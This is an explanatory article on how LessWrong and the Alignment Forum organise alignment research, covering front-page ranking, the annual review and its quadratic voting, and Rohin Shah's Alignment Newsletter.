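# Reviews, newsletters, wikis and models that organise alignment research on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

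## The forums and the problem these projects address

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the aims that people intend. Much of its early theory appeared as posts on two linked websites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and a good part of it was never published in a journal or at a conference. Most people who read a forum post do so within days of its publication. Since about 2015, researchers and volunteers have tried to keep the older work in use by voting on old posts, summarising new papers, surveying the field, writing wikis, drawing models of the field's main arguments and building databases. Some of these projects have since stopped.

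### Two forums on one database

LessWrong is a public forum about reasoning well. AI has long been a secondary topic there and now accounts for a large share of the site. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009, after three years of writing for the group blog Overcoming Bias. He had also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. According to the LessWrong FAQ, the site has many AI posts partly because of the readers his essays attracted. By 2015 activity had dropped to a fraction of its peak. A full-time team relaunched the site in late 2017 and now operates as Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in Berkeley that relies on donations to run the site. In December 2025 Lightcone counted 4.2 million users and 22 million page views on LessWrong for the year. It needed about $2 million to operate through 2026. Its head expected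 to shut the organisation down if it raised less than $1.4 million, but promised to find a home for the site's content.

Anyone can open an account on LessWrong and write about almost anything. Moderators review new users' first contributions, reject some, and sort the posts they accept into two classes. A frontpage post has to be relevant to the site's main topics, likely to stay relevant, and written to explain rather than persuade. Everything else is a personal blogpost, which the default front page hides. Moderators now have more to check. Lightcone reported that the amount of new material more than tripled in 2025 and that much of it broke the site's rules on AI-generated text.

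The Alignment Forum, which the same team launched in 2018, is much harder to get into. *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, a 2021 FAQ that is still the forum's about page, put the membership at 50 to 100 people, who can post and comment without review. To join, a person needs several existing members to be excited about their work, and a job in alignment research is not enough. When a user complained about this in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, an administrator answered that the team seldom accepts applications and prefers to send invitations in rounds.

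Everything on the Alignment Forum appears automatically on LessWrong, according to AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome and FAQ*, and any Alignment Forum member can promote a LessWrong post or comment to the Alignment Forum. Someone whose post is promoted can then join the discussion of it there. Since August 2021, non-members have also been able to submit work directly and wait a few days for a decision. By that year, several hundred researchers had contributed about two thousand posts. The forum had far fewer members than contributors, so promotion must have brought in many of the contributors. In practice, a small group selects which alignment writing from LessWrong appears on the Alignment Forum.

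### What decides which posts people read

Readers vote posts up or down, and the total is the post's karma. Votes can be ordinary or strong, and those from users with a lot of karma count for more. The Alignment Forum keeps a separate score, so a crossposted item shows two. LessWrong asks its users to upvote what they want to see more of, so high karma doesn't necessarily mean that readers think a post is correct. A post that collects a hundred points in its first hours stays in view and collects more, while an equally good one that starts slowly can drop out of view.

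The front page weighs karma against age. LessWrong took its formula from Hacker News, a technology forum, and *Inside the news.yc ranking formula* (2009) gives the version in use there at the time:

$$\text{rank}=\frac{(\text{score}-1)^{0.8}}{(\text{age in hours}+2)^{1.8}}\times\text{penalties}$$

The exponent on age is larger than the exponent on votes, so even a post that gathers votes at a steady rate forever will fall in the ranking. Its score grows in proportion to its age, but its rank still falls roughly as one over its age. With these constants, a week-old post needs about 68 times as many points as a day-old post to rank equally. A day-old post with 50 points would tie with a week-old post with roughly 3,350. LessWrong's own constants may differ, but the curve has the same shape. The number of competing posts has also grown. LessWrong's annual review, a vote on old posts, had 1,500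 posts to consider for 2018 and 4,250 for 2021.

Tags, which label posts by subject, can raise or lower a post's ranking. LessWrong boosts posts tagged Rationality or World Modeling by default, so an AI post without either tag starts at a disadvantage. The team made this change when AI posts seemed about to dominate the site. Users can set their own weights for tags. Each tag also has a page that collects its posts, where readers can find them however old they are.

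Two other features, curation and sequences, keep posts in view for longer. Moderators pick about three posts a week as "curated" and email them to a list that had passed 30,000 subscribers by January 2025. Typically more than half open the email. Curation brings a post a second burst of readers, but the curated box on the front page holds only the three latest picks. A sequence is an ordered set of posts, like a short book. Any user can make one, and moderators put those they think most valuable in the site's library. Sequences do not move down a list as they age, but readers have to know that one exists or go looking for it.

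In *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users* (2024), the LessWrong team acknowledged a flaw in ranking posts by recency, which is that the most important posts for a newcomer are extremely unlikely to all date from the last week or two. The team therefore filled half of the list with suggestions from a commercial recommendation engine. The first version raised click-through by 20 to 30 percent, but the team found that it did so by showing people the most clickbait-like posts. The team then required half of the suggestions to be more than a year old and another 30 percent to be between a month and a year old, which lost some of the added clicks.

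Old posts now resurface, at least for people who log in. The recommendation engine learns from which posts readers open, whether they scroll as far as the comments, and how they vote. Because readers vote much less on old posts, the engine has little data for distinguishing a good old argument from one that is merely inviting. Lightcone went further in 2025 with a new front-page feed that draws on the archive, but its head thought the feed showed too many old posts and too little current discussion. How quickly posts fade from view depends partly on how the site tunes these systems, and nobody has found a setting that pleases everyone.

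### Why fading matters here

The Alignment Forum's founders chose a forum over a journal because they wanted immediate publication, ratings from many readers and work that people could share with a link. They hoped the site would become the field's "archive and library". The choice seems to have helped with teaching, at least. Lightcone said in a fundraising appeal that learning the field from public material in 2017 was close to impossible or took more than 200 hours, and that by 2020 a newcomer could manage with 20 to 30 hours of good LessWrong posts. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, was less enthusiastic. He wrote in 2020 that the Alignment Forum had improved the field's teaching materials from 0.1 to 3 out of 10.

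An archive also needs upkeep, and the forum's own advice to beginners is poorly maintained. Its FAQ sends them to four sequences. One reader who found the list in late 2021 began with the first, *Embedded Agency*, which is about agents that are part of the world they reason about. The reader found it a confusing introduction and had little idea that anything important lay outside the four. A later commenter pointed out that the list has nothing on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, which had by then become one of the field's largest areas.

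Even a neglected journal paper has a permanent identifier, an index entry and usually at least one round of expert review, while a forum post may have none of these. Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, managing editors of the Alignment Journal, which they announced in 2026, argue that forums are fast but lack quality certification and stable indexing, and that reviewers' attention follows trends. They are particularly concerned about theoretical work that needs closer assessment than a blog post gets but doesn't suit a machine-learning conference. The journal's published plans describe feedback on the forums as "extremely uneven and illegible", often with no deep expert review for anything but the most popular work. People founding a journal have an interest in saying this, but one would also expect uneven feedback from the ranking formula, because critics have to see a post before they can criticise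 it.

In late summer 2026, the Alignment Journal was inviting selected papers and planned to take open submissions from October. It plans to pay reviewers, probably $500 to $2,000 a paper, and to publish a reader's guide written by a reviewer with each accepted paper. This may help new work, but it does nothing for the thousands of posts already in the archive.

The first shallow review of alignment research, a 2023 survey of active research agendas, described the wider problem. A research agenda is a line of work that spans several papers and people with a shared aim or method. The reviewers complained that existing maps of the field were mostly too old to guide anyone and that the field had "nearly no ratchet", meaning almost no mechanism for holding on to its gains. They said it lacked common knowledge of who is doing what and why, which ideas people have dropped and for what reason, which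 ones have come back under a new name, and how one line of work relates to another. One reviewer added that the live agendas had changed completely in five years.

The people who made this claim had just built a map, and they offered no measurements to support it. Their own entries lend it some support, because many have a question mark where the headcount or the published criticism should be. The complaint also covers more than fading posts. A reader who saw the best post of 2019 on the front page would still not learn that a group elsewhere was now pursuing the idea under another title, or that the post's author had given up on it in 2021, because people seldom write a post to announce that they have stopped.

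### Selecting, summarising and structuring

Projects that try to supply a ratchet do up to three jobs. Selecting, or curation, means choosing which existing work deserves attention, without changing it. Summarising means restating a work briefly, so that a reader can take in its main point or decide whether to read the whole. Structuring, or synthesis, means combining many works into a new text, map or model that people can use in place of the originals. Each job takes more effort than the one before. A voter can select a post in a minute, a summariser has to understand it, and a synthesiser has to understand how it bears on fifty others and keep that account up to date.

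Nine cases, some of them groups of similar projects, cover most of what people have tried:

- The LessWrong annual review selects: users vote on posts that are at least a year old, with written reviews to inform the vote.
- The Alignment Newsletter, which ran from 2018 to 2022, selected new papers and posts and summarised them.
- The newsletters and digests that came after it do the same two jobs, in varying proportions.
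- The surveys that one or two authors wrote between 2016 and 2022 mainly summarised, with some structuring where an author sorted the field by approach or by organisation.
- The shallow reviews since 2023 mainly structure, by sorting current work into a taxonomy of agendas, and give each agenda only a very short summary.
- Arbital, a wiki, structured: its writers explained concepts on linked pages instead of reporting on papers one at a time.
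- Later wikis and question-and-answer sites summarise and structure, mostly for newcomers.
- MTAIR, a project to model the arguments about AI risk, is the purest case of structuring. Its authors drew the arguments as a diagram of connected cruxes, a crux being a disputed claim such that changing one's mind about it would change one's wider conclusion.
- Databases, datasets and search tools select by deciding what to include, and structure by labelling it so that people or programs can retrieve it.

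### What would count as use

Page views and karma measure attention, which a forum already supplies. Lightcone says its own traffic numbers matter only if the reading reaches people with influence and improves their decisions. Uptake, meaning later work that draws on a project, leaves four kinds of evidence.

Links and citations are the easiest to count. A link shows that a later writer knew of a post and thought it worth pointing to, but not that the writer tested the claim, agreed with it or read to the end. Some links are close to boilerplate. More than half of the links that LessWrong lists to its own FAQ come from monthly welcome threads. A lack of links is weak evidence too, because ideas also spread in conversation. LessWrong's guidance for its annual review sensibly ranks what reviewers can say about a post. Calling it great tells voters little, saying that one often sends people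 to it is better, and saying what it helped them understand or which plans it changed is better still.

Reusing a project's text or data takes more effort than linking to it. Someone who builds a search tool on another person's summaries, for example, has judged them good enough to use instead of writing new ones. But people can also reuse material without checking it, and then they copy its mistakes. A dataset can also pass from one tool to the next without anyone finding out whether it helped readers.

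Influence on decisions, such as awarding a grant, choosing a research topic or dropping a plan, comes closest to what most of these projects were for. It is also the hardest effect to establish, because the evidence is usually somebody's memory. The best-known attempt covers the forums as a whole. Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, surveyed people whose work on catastrophic risks it thought promising about what had influenced them. About 200 people responded in 2020 and 350 in 2023. In the second survey, about 40 listed LessWrong, not counting Yudkowsky's writing, among their top four influences. Eli Rose, a grantmaker there, thinks this is good evidence of an effect on careers, but warns that such a survey mostly reaches people who benefited and is bad at catching harm. The survey also doesn't show whether a single post, a newsletter or the community influenced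 a respondent.

Similarity to forum writing is weaker evidence of the forums' influence than people's recollections are. Before an AI summit, Matt Clifford, chair of the British research agency ARIA, noticed that the risks people in China wanted to discuss were grouped much as they would be in a LessWrong post, but he said he did not know how much of this was causal.

The last kind of evidence is a successor, meaning a later project that takes over an earlier one's categories, code, text or readers. A successor shows that somebody thought the job was worth doing again and the first attempt was worth starting from. A new team that admires an old wiki but writes everything afresh has inherited nothing from it, so its work shows that people still want a wiki, and perhaps that the old one was of no use to the team.

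## The LessWrong annual review

Each December, LessWrong asks its long-standing users which posts from an earlier year have lasting value. The first round began in late 2019 and covered posts from 2018. The team names each review after the year of the posts, so the 2024 review ran from December 2025 to February 2026. In *The LessWrong 2019 Review*, Oliver Habryka (2020), the head of the LessWrong team, explained that after a year readers have got over their initial excitement but can still remember how useful an idea was to them.

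### One cycle

A review cycle lasts about eight weeks. In the first two weeks, anyone whose account predates the year under review can vote for that year's posts. LessWrong suggests a vote of 1 for a good post, 4 for a quite important one and 9 for "a crucial piece of intellectual progress". One positive vote puts a post on a dashboard where other voters will see it, and a second moves it to the discussion phase.

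During the four-week discussion phase, people write reviews, which are specially labelled comments. Anybody can write one, including the post's author and people who can't vote. The team wants to hear whether a post's claims are accurate, how the post affected the reviewer, whether anyone could test part of it and what work should follow. A post needs at least one review to reach the final vote.

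That vote takes the last two weeks. The voting page makes people at least skim the reviews before they finalise a vote. The team publishes the results and treats them as a strong guide to which posts to feature, but keeps some editorial discretion.

Few posts make it through the annual review. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* (RobertM, 2026) reports that in the latest round, LessWrong users had written 4,826 posts in the year and nominated 671 of them, or about one in seven. The 196 posts that received both a review and a positive vote total went on to the final vote, about one in 25 of all posts. The team chose the top 50 as winners, about one in a hundred.

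In the first review, users nominated a post by writing a comment in its favour, and a post needed two such comments. Only users with at least 1,000 karma could vote. For the 2019 review, the team let everyone who had registered before 2019 vote but counted the votes of high-karma users separately, and Habryka expected to give the high-karma result about 70 percent of the weight. In the 2020 review, preliminary votes replaced written nominations because the site had too many posts to sift by comment. The 2021 review was the first to accept work published elsewhere.

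For several years, users with at least 1,000 karma had three times the voting weight of users with less. The 2023 review instead weighted each user's votes in proportion to the weight of their strong votes elsewhere on the site, and the 2024 review did the same.

### How the votes add up

The system is a form of quadratic voting, in which each further step of support for one post costs more than the last. Ben Pace (2019), in *Quadratic voting for the 2018 Review*, set the price of the first vote for a post at 1 point, the second at 2 and the *n*th at *n*. A vote of strength *n* therefore costs

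$$1+2+\dots+n=\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

and each voter has 500 points. A vote of strength 1 costs 1 point, strength 4 costs 10 and strength 9 costs 45. Negative votes cost the same as positive ones.

Suppose two people each had 500 points to spend on the 75 posts on the 2018 ballot. The first thought 50 of them quite important and gave each a 4, which used 50 × 10 = 500 points for a total of 200 votes. The second cared about only one post and gave it a 31, the strongest vote possible, which used 31 × 32 / 2 = 496 points. The second voter moved a single post nearly eight times as far as the first moved any, but cast less than a sixth as many votes. If every vote took the same number of points, anyone with a favourite would have reason to put all 500 points on it. Because each extra vote on a post takes more points than the last, a voter should stop adding votes when the next one is worth less to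 them than the points it takes. The final spread therefore gives some indication of how much the voter values each post.

Some people concentrated their votes anyway. One 2018 voter used 465 points to give the post *Realism about Rationality* a score of −30, and the team concluded that this was intentional. Most posts that year had only 10 to 20 voters. Pace (2020) estimated in *2018 Review* that a change of 10 to 15 points moved a post about ten places, so that one ballot may have lowered the post by twenty places or more.

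Readers soon found a flaw in the scheme. A ranking depends only on the gaps between scores, so a voter can lower every vote by the same amount without changing the result. The first voter above could have given the 50 favoured posts a 2 and the other 25 a −2. The gap would still be 4, but the ballot would use 50 × 3 + 25 × 3 = 225 points instead of 500, leaving 275 available. One voter admitted to doing something like this. Adjusting every ballot to average zero would close the loophole, but the organisers also wanted a negative vote to mean that somebody disliked the post.

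Jameson Quinn, a voting theorist and LessWrong author, at first thought there was about a 50% chance that quadratic voting was a bad idea for the review, because it does little to stop factions from voting together. On reflection, Quinn found it hard to suggest anything better for LessWrong's voters, who were engaged, fond of arithmetic and not very factional.

The first count also had mistakes. For half the voting period, the page listed posts in a fixed order, and those near the top drew 15 to 30 percent more voters. Because of a bug, negative votes used slightly too few points. The team threw out one ballot that had used 10,000 points. Pace thought the final ranking was accurate to within about ten places.

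### Seven years of results

| Posts from | Written | Nominated | In the final vote | Reviewers | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,500 | 75 | 75 | 39 | 59 |
| 2019 | – | – | 116 | – | 88 |
| 2020 | – | 402 | – | – | – |
| 2021 | 4,250 | 291 or 452 | 149 | – | 238 |
| 2022 | 5,330 | 339 | – | – | – |
| 2023 | 6,264 | 662 | 209 | 100 | – |
| 2024 | 4,826 | 671 | 196 | 94 | 363 |

Sources differ on how many posts were nominated for 2021. *The LessWrong 2022 Review* (RobertM, 2023) reports 291 for 2021 and 339 for 2022, but *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* (2023) reports 452 for 2021. The figure of 452 probably includes posts with a single vote, and 291 only those with the two votes needed to advance. If so, the apparent doubling between 2022 and 2023 may come from a change in what the team counted.

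The number of voters has grown about sixfold, partly because the eligibility rules were loosened. In the first year, 59 of 430 eligible people voted, all with at least 1,000 karma. *2019 Review* (Arnold and Habryka, 2021) reports that 88 people voted the following year, 61 of whom had that much karma. Habryka was encouraged by the rise in participation, but there was hardly any rise among people who could have voted in both years. The number of reviewers has grown more slowly, and it dipped slightly in the latest round.

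Alignment posts have done well in the review from the start. They made up 20 of the 75 posts on the 2018 ballot and took the first two places. *Embedded Agents*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, from the *Embedded Agency* sequence, came first. In 2019 high-karma voters ranked Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* first. It describes how people might gradually lose control to AI systems. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, about trained models that pursue goals of their own, came second. In 2021 a report on *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows, came fourth overall. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* was in first place after the nomination stage of the 2022 review. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took first place in 2024 and had five other posts in the top 50.

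Voters have also rewarded posts that organise other people's work. A long annual survey of alignment papers and charities was among the top AI posts for 2018, and the shallow review of 2023 came 45th in *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* (2025).

### Books, money and the permanent page

The team turned the first three reviews into printed books. Pace planned to go down the ranking until the selected posts reached about 100,000 words, enough for a 350-page volume. *A Map that Reflects the Territory*, from the 2018 posts, went on sale in December 2020. *The Engines of Cognition* followed a year later and *The Carving of Reality* in August 2023, about 18 months after the vote it drew on. The editors left out the annual survey of papers and charities, which voters had wanted to keep, because it was extremely long and much of it would mean little to readers three years on.

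LessWrong's index of the reviews lists no book for the 2021 posts. Winning posts now instead get artwork on their own pages and a place on the Best of LessWrong page. One reader, commenting on *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* (2024), worried that people would open posts for the pictures.

Prizes have been modest and sometimes late. For the first review, the team offered a $2,000 pool for authors and another $2,000 for reviewers, and it paid the reviewers $1,500. *Please Critique Things for the Review!* (2020) presented the equal pools as a deliberate invitation to criticise. The team paid the prizes for the 2019 posts more than ten months after the results, because it had got sidetracked. For 2020, Lightcone put $10,000 into the main prize pool for authors and gave reviewers another $3,600. *The 2021 Review Phase* (2023) offered roughly $50 for a review with substantive information. The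 index lists no prizes after those for the 2021 review.

Best of LessWrong probably does more than the books did to keep old posts in use. It gives each winner a short summary, and the home pages of both forums show winners in rotating spotlights. Since the 2023 annual review, reviews with at least 10 karma have appeared alongside the posts they discuss. For example, a reader who comes across an essay on AI control (getting safe work out of models that may be untrustworthy) can see John Wentworth's objection without searching the comments.

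The team has also tried to make the review matter outside December. Users can bet in prediction markets on which new posts will later rank highly, and the price of a bet estimates the post's chances, in principle a year or more before the review. But bettors gain by guessing what voters will like, so the markets can't correct the voters' mistakes.

### What the organisers want from it

The review's public aims have consistently been to reward lasting work, collect the best of it, and show people what others on the site think of it. *2020 Review* (2022) added that the vote could guide later efforts to compile and distil the posts. The team also hoped the review would show whether its own work on the site was producing anything.

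Raymond Arnold, who has run many of the reviews and posts as Raemon, thinks these aims are only about half of the purpose. On this account, the ranking gives people a reason to reread old posts, argue about them and work out how the ideas fit together, which builds a deep understanding that a site can't easily reward directly. Arnold calls that side effect "sort of the main point".

If so, the written reviews matter more than the order of the list, and they have been harder to get. Arnold thought the biggest problem with the early rounds was the weak incentive to write thoughtful reviews. People might notice a critique when it appeared, but a reader who followed a link to the post years later would probably miss it. Showing reviews next to the winning posts was meant to fix this.

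The best reviews can show voters a different way to frame a whole problem, which ordinary comments seldom do. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist, won the top reviewing prize in 2018. One of her prizewinning reviews answered a post in which Christiano had defined alignment by an agent's motives, so that an AI that means well counts as aligned even when its mistakes cause harm. Kosoy argued that it was more useful to separate defining what the AI should do from getting it to optimise for that, and she related both her division and Christiano's to existing research.

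### Is the vote any good?

The review exists partly to correct for popularity. An organiser, commenting on *Voting Phase of 2018 LW Review* (2020), argued that upvotes reward exciting posts and comments reward controversial ones. The vote's results do differ from karma. One reader calculated a correlation of 0.355 between a 2018 post's karma and its review score, or 0.425 without one outlier. The post with the most karma that year, a post-mortem of the wiki Arbital, wasn't selected.

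Habryka takes the weak correlation between votes and karma as a sign that the effort is worthwhile, since a vote that merely reproduced the karma ranking would add nothing. This is fair, but noise in the vote would also weaken the correlation, and the vote was noisy, with a median of 17 voters per post. The calculation also covers only nominated posts, most of which readers already liked, and leaving out unpopular posts tends to lower a correlation. The vote clearly carries information that karma lacks, but nobody has tested whether that information is more accurate.

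Arnold (2020), in *Reviewing the Review*, suspected that some people were voting on how prestigious a post should be rather than how useful it was. For example, one voter said they had heavily marked down the essay that was the outlier in the karma figures because of its author's conduct, which they believed the essay was designed to justify. Arnold replied that this was a legitimate use of a ballot that asked only one question. He hoped to separate truth, usefulness and reputation the next year, but the latest reviews still use one scale.

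Another critic objected that the process is designed to identify posts worth praising but not influential mistakes. The critic proposed an "anti-review" of the posts that had once seemed most exciting and turned out to be most wrong. A defender answered that removing the winners from the most upvoted posts would produce such a list without extra work. That wouldn't work well, because the list would also include good posts that nobody remembered to nominate.

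The rules discourage some criticism. A post needs a review to reach the final vote, so the first person to criticise it may put it on the ballot. A user suggested that reviews flagged as critical shouldn't count towards the threshold. Arnold pointed out that any review also brings a post back to the front page, where its admirers may see it and vote.

Active users have more influence by design. They get more voting weight, and they have read enough posts to spend a budget of 500 points, while an occasional reader may not find enough to vote on. However, when the team compared the different tallies for 2019, it found no major differences in the top ten or so, or in the 40 to 50 posts eligible for the book. That comparison predates the sliding scale, which gives the heaviest users more weight than they had then.

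### Few experts

The complaint that most voters can't judge technical work is harder to answer. Pace raised it before the first vote and gave three replies: alignment research didn't need this review to recognise all of its best ideas, some of those ideas were useful to any careful thinker, and users could sensibly rely on the opinions of researchers they trusted. Relying on trusted researchers is reasonable for an individual, but if many voters defer to the same few, a high total reflects fewer independent judgements than it seems to. When the team counted only Alignment Forum members' 2018 votes, a technical post titled *Are minimal circuits daemon-free?* rose into the top ten.

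A post can rank low in the review when an expert who values it does not write about it. This happened in the 2019 review to *Thoughts on Human Models*, which argued for considering AI systems that do not model people. Garrabrant co-wrote the post, and a colleague of his thought it was among the five or so most important alignment posts on LessWrong in five years. The colleague had not reviewed it because he or she was short of time and felt that praise without detailed reasons would carry little weight.

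The argument took place in the comments on the results, too late to inform any votes, though it was the kind of exchange Arnold hopes for. Garrabrant guessed that the post had failed because it offered no alternative plan. He now thought the real reason for the post's position was that safe reasoning about people is hard to tell from dangerous reasoning, whereas an AI that thinks only about transistors, say, would be easier to check. Another researcher doubted that the approach was workable and thought the risks it addressed were small compared with those of alignment in general. They also debated whether an AI that learns to predict people thereby learns to manipulate them.

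### A separate review for alignment

Arnold proposed a separate alignment review in 2020 and sketched several versions. In one, the Alignment Forum would judge only its own posts. In another, a new body would represent the whole field. The forum could also judge all alignment research, with or without the agreement of outside researchers. Arnold preferred to seek their agreement, partly to get them involved.

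Rohin Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, objected that the forum represented one side of the field. He distinguished a camp associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the rationalist community from nearly everyone else. The two camps disagreed about which problems mattered and what good work looked like, so he expected one camp's ratings of the other's work to have little to do with its usefulness. By his count, two people from his own centre were really part of the forum, and one each from OpenAI and DeepMind. He thought newcomers would take the ranking for the field's verdict, and that people rarely changed camps once they had settled into one.

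Arnold answered that science depends on people being judged by standards they did not choose, as routinely happens at journals and conferences. Another commenter saw nothing wrong with one school drawing its members' attention to a good paper from another school. Shah didn't object to such recommendations, though he predicted that there would be few. He worried about an official-looking ranking in a field that had no other public ranking. Somebody suggested giving each large organisation a block of votes. Shah replied that this wouldn't help with researchers who would decide that the review wasn't worth their time.

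Shimi, Collman and Perret ran a smaller experiment, *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, in which they reviewed individual posts, without ranking them, to get an idea of what peer review in the field might look like. When adamShimi (2021) asked for candidates in *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review*, Wentworth cautioned that much of the forum's work consists of tentatively exploring concepts, and that people must remain willing to discuss incomplete ideas.

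In January 2023 the LessWrong team made another, less ambitious attempt. *Review AI Alignment posts* (2023) asked researchers to use the existing annual review as a test bed, with 88 alignment posts from 2021 already nominated. The post named Shah among the people who had wanted more review. He replied that his opinion was mixed. He argued that reviewers would need better judgement than the authors to fix the field's confusions, and would probably repeat old disagreements about whether a project was worth doing. He wanted reviewers to check the details, so that he could tell how far to trust a result. One commenter said that a reviewer only has to make different mistakes from the author, not fewer. Shah accepted this but still didn't expect reviewers to catch much.

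He reviewed work himself, mostly papers, and sent his comments privately to their authors. Making a review public would take perhaps ten times the effort, because he would have to write it for readers with very different backgrounds and hold it to a higher standard. This may best explain why the separate review never took shape. Experts were already reviewing work, but their comments stayed in private documents, and nobody was paying for the extra work of publishing them. Arnold suggested that checking details might be most useful soon after publication, with the big-picture assessment left until two years later. The Alignment Journal's paid reviewers now do the detailed checking.

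### The cost in time

Before the first vote, Pace could fill in a ballot of 75 posts in about 20 minutes, while Arnold needed about two hours of hard work. Busy users were later asked for half an hour of nominating and two short reviews, then three more informative reviews, then a final vote on at least six posts. In the 2024 review, only 135 of the 363 voters cast six or more votes. If all 363 had spent the half hour on nominations, that phase would have taken about 180 hours in total, not counting writing reviews or the team's work on the software.

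A critic of the first round noted how few people had voted on each post and hoped each voter was buying 50 books. A member of the team agreed that the project was a heavy burden on both staff and users, and wanted a proper assessment before committing to a second round. Arnold's retrospective favoured the review, but Arnold conceded in it that a few people had done most of the reviewing. Several users said that reviewing felt like work, whereas forums are good at making intellectual work feel like play.

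The team has never fully settled whether the review needs two months. Arnold wonders every November whether a one-week vote would do, but finds the reviewing rewarding once it starts. RobertM, one of the more sceptical members, joked that the team argues about it every year until momentum decides. The list alone probably wouldn't justify two months, since a short vote could produce a similar one. The case for the longer process depends on the reviews and what readers and authors do because of them.

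### Evidence of use

Links to the results are few and mostly internal. LessWrong lists 19 pingbacks (links from later posts and comments) to the 2018 results. At least six come from announcements and discussions of the review or its book, and none comes from an alignment research post. The 2019 results have seven pingbacks, including one from a podcast episode on power-seeking AI. These counts understate the review's effect, because a person who finds a post through the review will link to that post rather than to the results.

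Counting links to the winners wouldn't show the review's effect either. In December 2023, while nominations for the 2022 review were open, Arnold published a list of posts ranked by pingback count. Such a list helps voters see which posts later writers have used, but those links came before the vote. Measuring the effect would require comparing winners with similar posts that narrowly lost, to see whether the winners gained more links afterwards.

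There is better evidence that the review changed some of the posts. Arnold knew of at least four people who had updated a post for the first round, and later put the number of substantial rewrites at three or more. Two of those authors worked for LessWrong. In the second round, Alex Turner rewrote a post on why many goals give an agent reason to seek power, and Daniel Kokotajlo published a re-examination of his own argument about whether one AI project could gain a decisive lead even if progress were gradual. These are few cases among hundreds of nominated posts. Habryka said the review should reduce research debt, the backlog of ideas that nobody has explained properly. A reader objected that tidying a post does much less than that, and Habryka clarified that he mainly hoped the review would show which good ideas needed a new explanation.

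The review also collects evidence of how posts influenced researchers that would otherwise go unrecorded. When Evan Hubinger nominated an FAQ on Christiano's research agenda, he wrote that the FAQ had been a major factor in his decision to work on that agenda. His comment is testimony about the FAQ's influence rather than the review's, but a count of links to the FAQ would not have shown its effect on his choice of research topic.

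The Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible, ran the clearest successor to LessWrong's review. It opened in December 2021 and covered everything posted on the forum before 2021. *Effective Altruism: The First Decade (Forum Review)* (2021) quoted LessWrong's reason for waiting a year before reviewing posts. The review had the same three phases as LessWrong's, but a post needed only one positive vote to be nominated. Users nominated 592 posts. In *Decade Review update posts need 1 review to advance*, an organiser, like LessWrong, called written reviews essential, and said they became more impressed by one post after a professional grantmaker said it had significantly influenced the grantmaker's work. The forum awarded $10,000 to authors and $2,500 to reviewers.

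The Effective Altruism Forum announced this as its first review but does not seem to have held a second. LessWrong, which has a paid team and starts its review on a regular date, has completed seven. The eighth, for posts from 2025, is due to open in December 2026, with results likely in February 2027.

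## The Alignment Newsletter, 2018 to 2022

The Alignment Newsletter relied mostly on one person, Rohin Shah, who read new work almost every week and summarised it for subscribers. Shah started it as a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley and continued after he moved to DeepMind. He published 173 issues between April 2018 and July 2022.

The idea came from a CHAI seminar, where somebody proposed that members take turns finding new papers for one another. Shah was already collecting and summarising papers for his own notes, as he recalled in *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019), so he offered to do it all himself. He tested the format on colleagues for nearly two months, and the first public issue went to Shah and one test recipient on 9 April 2018. He was careful because he thought people would try only a limited number of new things, and that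 few would have subscribed to his newsletter if several others on alignment had already failed.

### How Shah put an issue together

Shah found material through other newsletters, blogs, Twitter and Arxiv Sanity, a tool that recommends new preprints. He needed about five minutes to decide whether an item belonged in the newsletter, and spent most of his time reading and summarising. By spring 2019 he was seeing more controversy and less research on Twitter, and Arxiv Sanity had almost stopped working for him, so he had to ask his readers how to find papers.

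In 2021 he described in issue 149 how he chose articles. An article had to contain an idea that was new to the newsletter, with decent evidence that the idea was true or useful, and he had to see some way it could help an alignment researcher. Because he wanted new ideas, he usually skipped replications unless he had doubted the original result. He tried to cover nearly every good paper or post directly about alignment, but relied on quick judgements about everything else in machine learning.

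Each entry had a summary and often a separate opinion. The summary contained only statements that the article's authors would agree with. Shah usually left out claims he thought were wrong, but if one was central to the article, he reported it and generally put his disagreement in the opinion. He often let the authors comment on both parts before publication, and they mostly asked for small corrections. He thought the opinions were probably the newsletter's key feature, because authors tend to be too positive about their own work and a reader outside the subfield can't easily correct for that.

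Shah put an article in the newsletter's highlights section if he thought most technical alignment researchers would benefit from reading it. An excellent paper full of practical tips for training models on human feedback might still be left out, because many researchers don't train models that way.

He had a rule against strong criticism. He estimated that when he disliked a paper, there was a 90% chance that talking to its authors would improve his opinion of it. He also didn't want to alienate people or turn the field against an idea he had misunderstood. Harsher comments went into a private version for CHAI, while milder ones appeared in public. For example, a contributor named Zach pointed out that a paper on imitation learning lacked separate tests of its components.

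Shah accepted that holding back might give wrong impressions. He also left out mistaken claims, which could make a paper with one weak argument look sounder in the newsletter than it did in full. The entries would have been little help to anyone later searching for failed ideas, because the strongest objections were in CHAI's private copy, in emails or in comments elsewhere.

All the entries also went into a public spreadsheet, with columns such as category and summariser. Shah wrote a script that turned the newest rows into an email. It reported an error if an entry had an opinion but no summary, and it removed private criticisms from the public version. He later added a tag that automatically linked a new entry to an older one. He asked people to think of him as the keeper of a giant spreadsheet of alignment papers who happened to send out a weekly list of changes.

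Shah suggested that readers search the spreadsheet whenever they came across a new paper, or use its categories to begin a literature review. He searched it a couple of times a week, often to check what he had thought of something he read long before. He expected it to be less useful to others because the categories matched his way of thinking. The spreadsheet also contained little from before 2018, and he often left out good work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised agents, because he found it hard to understand.

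### One entry in detail

Issue 173 has an entry on *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind. The paper is about how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a bigger model and more training data. According to the abstract, the two should grow in equal proportion, and Chinchilla, a model built on this rule, outperformed a much larger one called Gopher.

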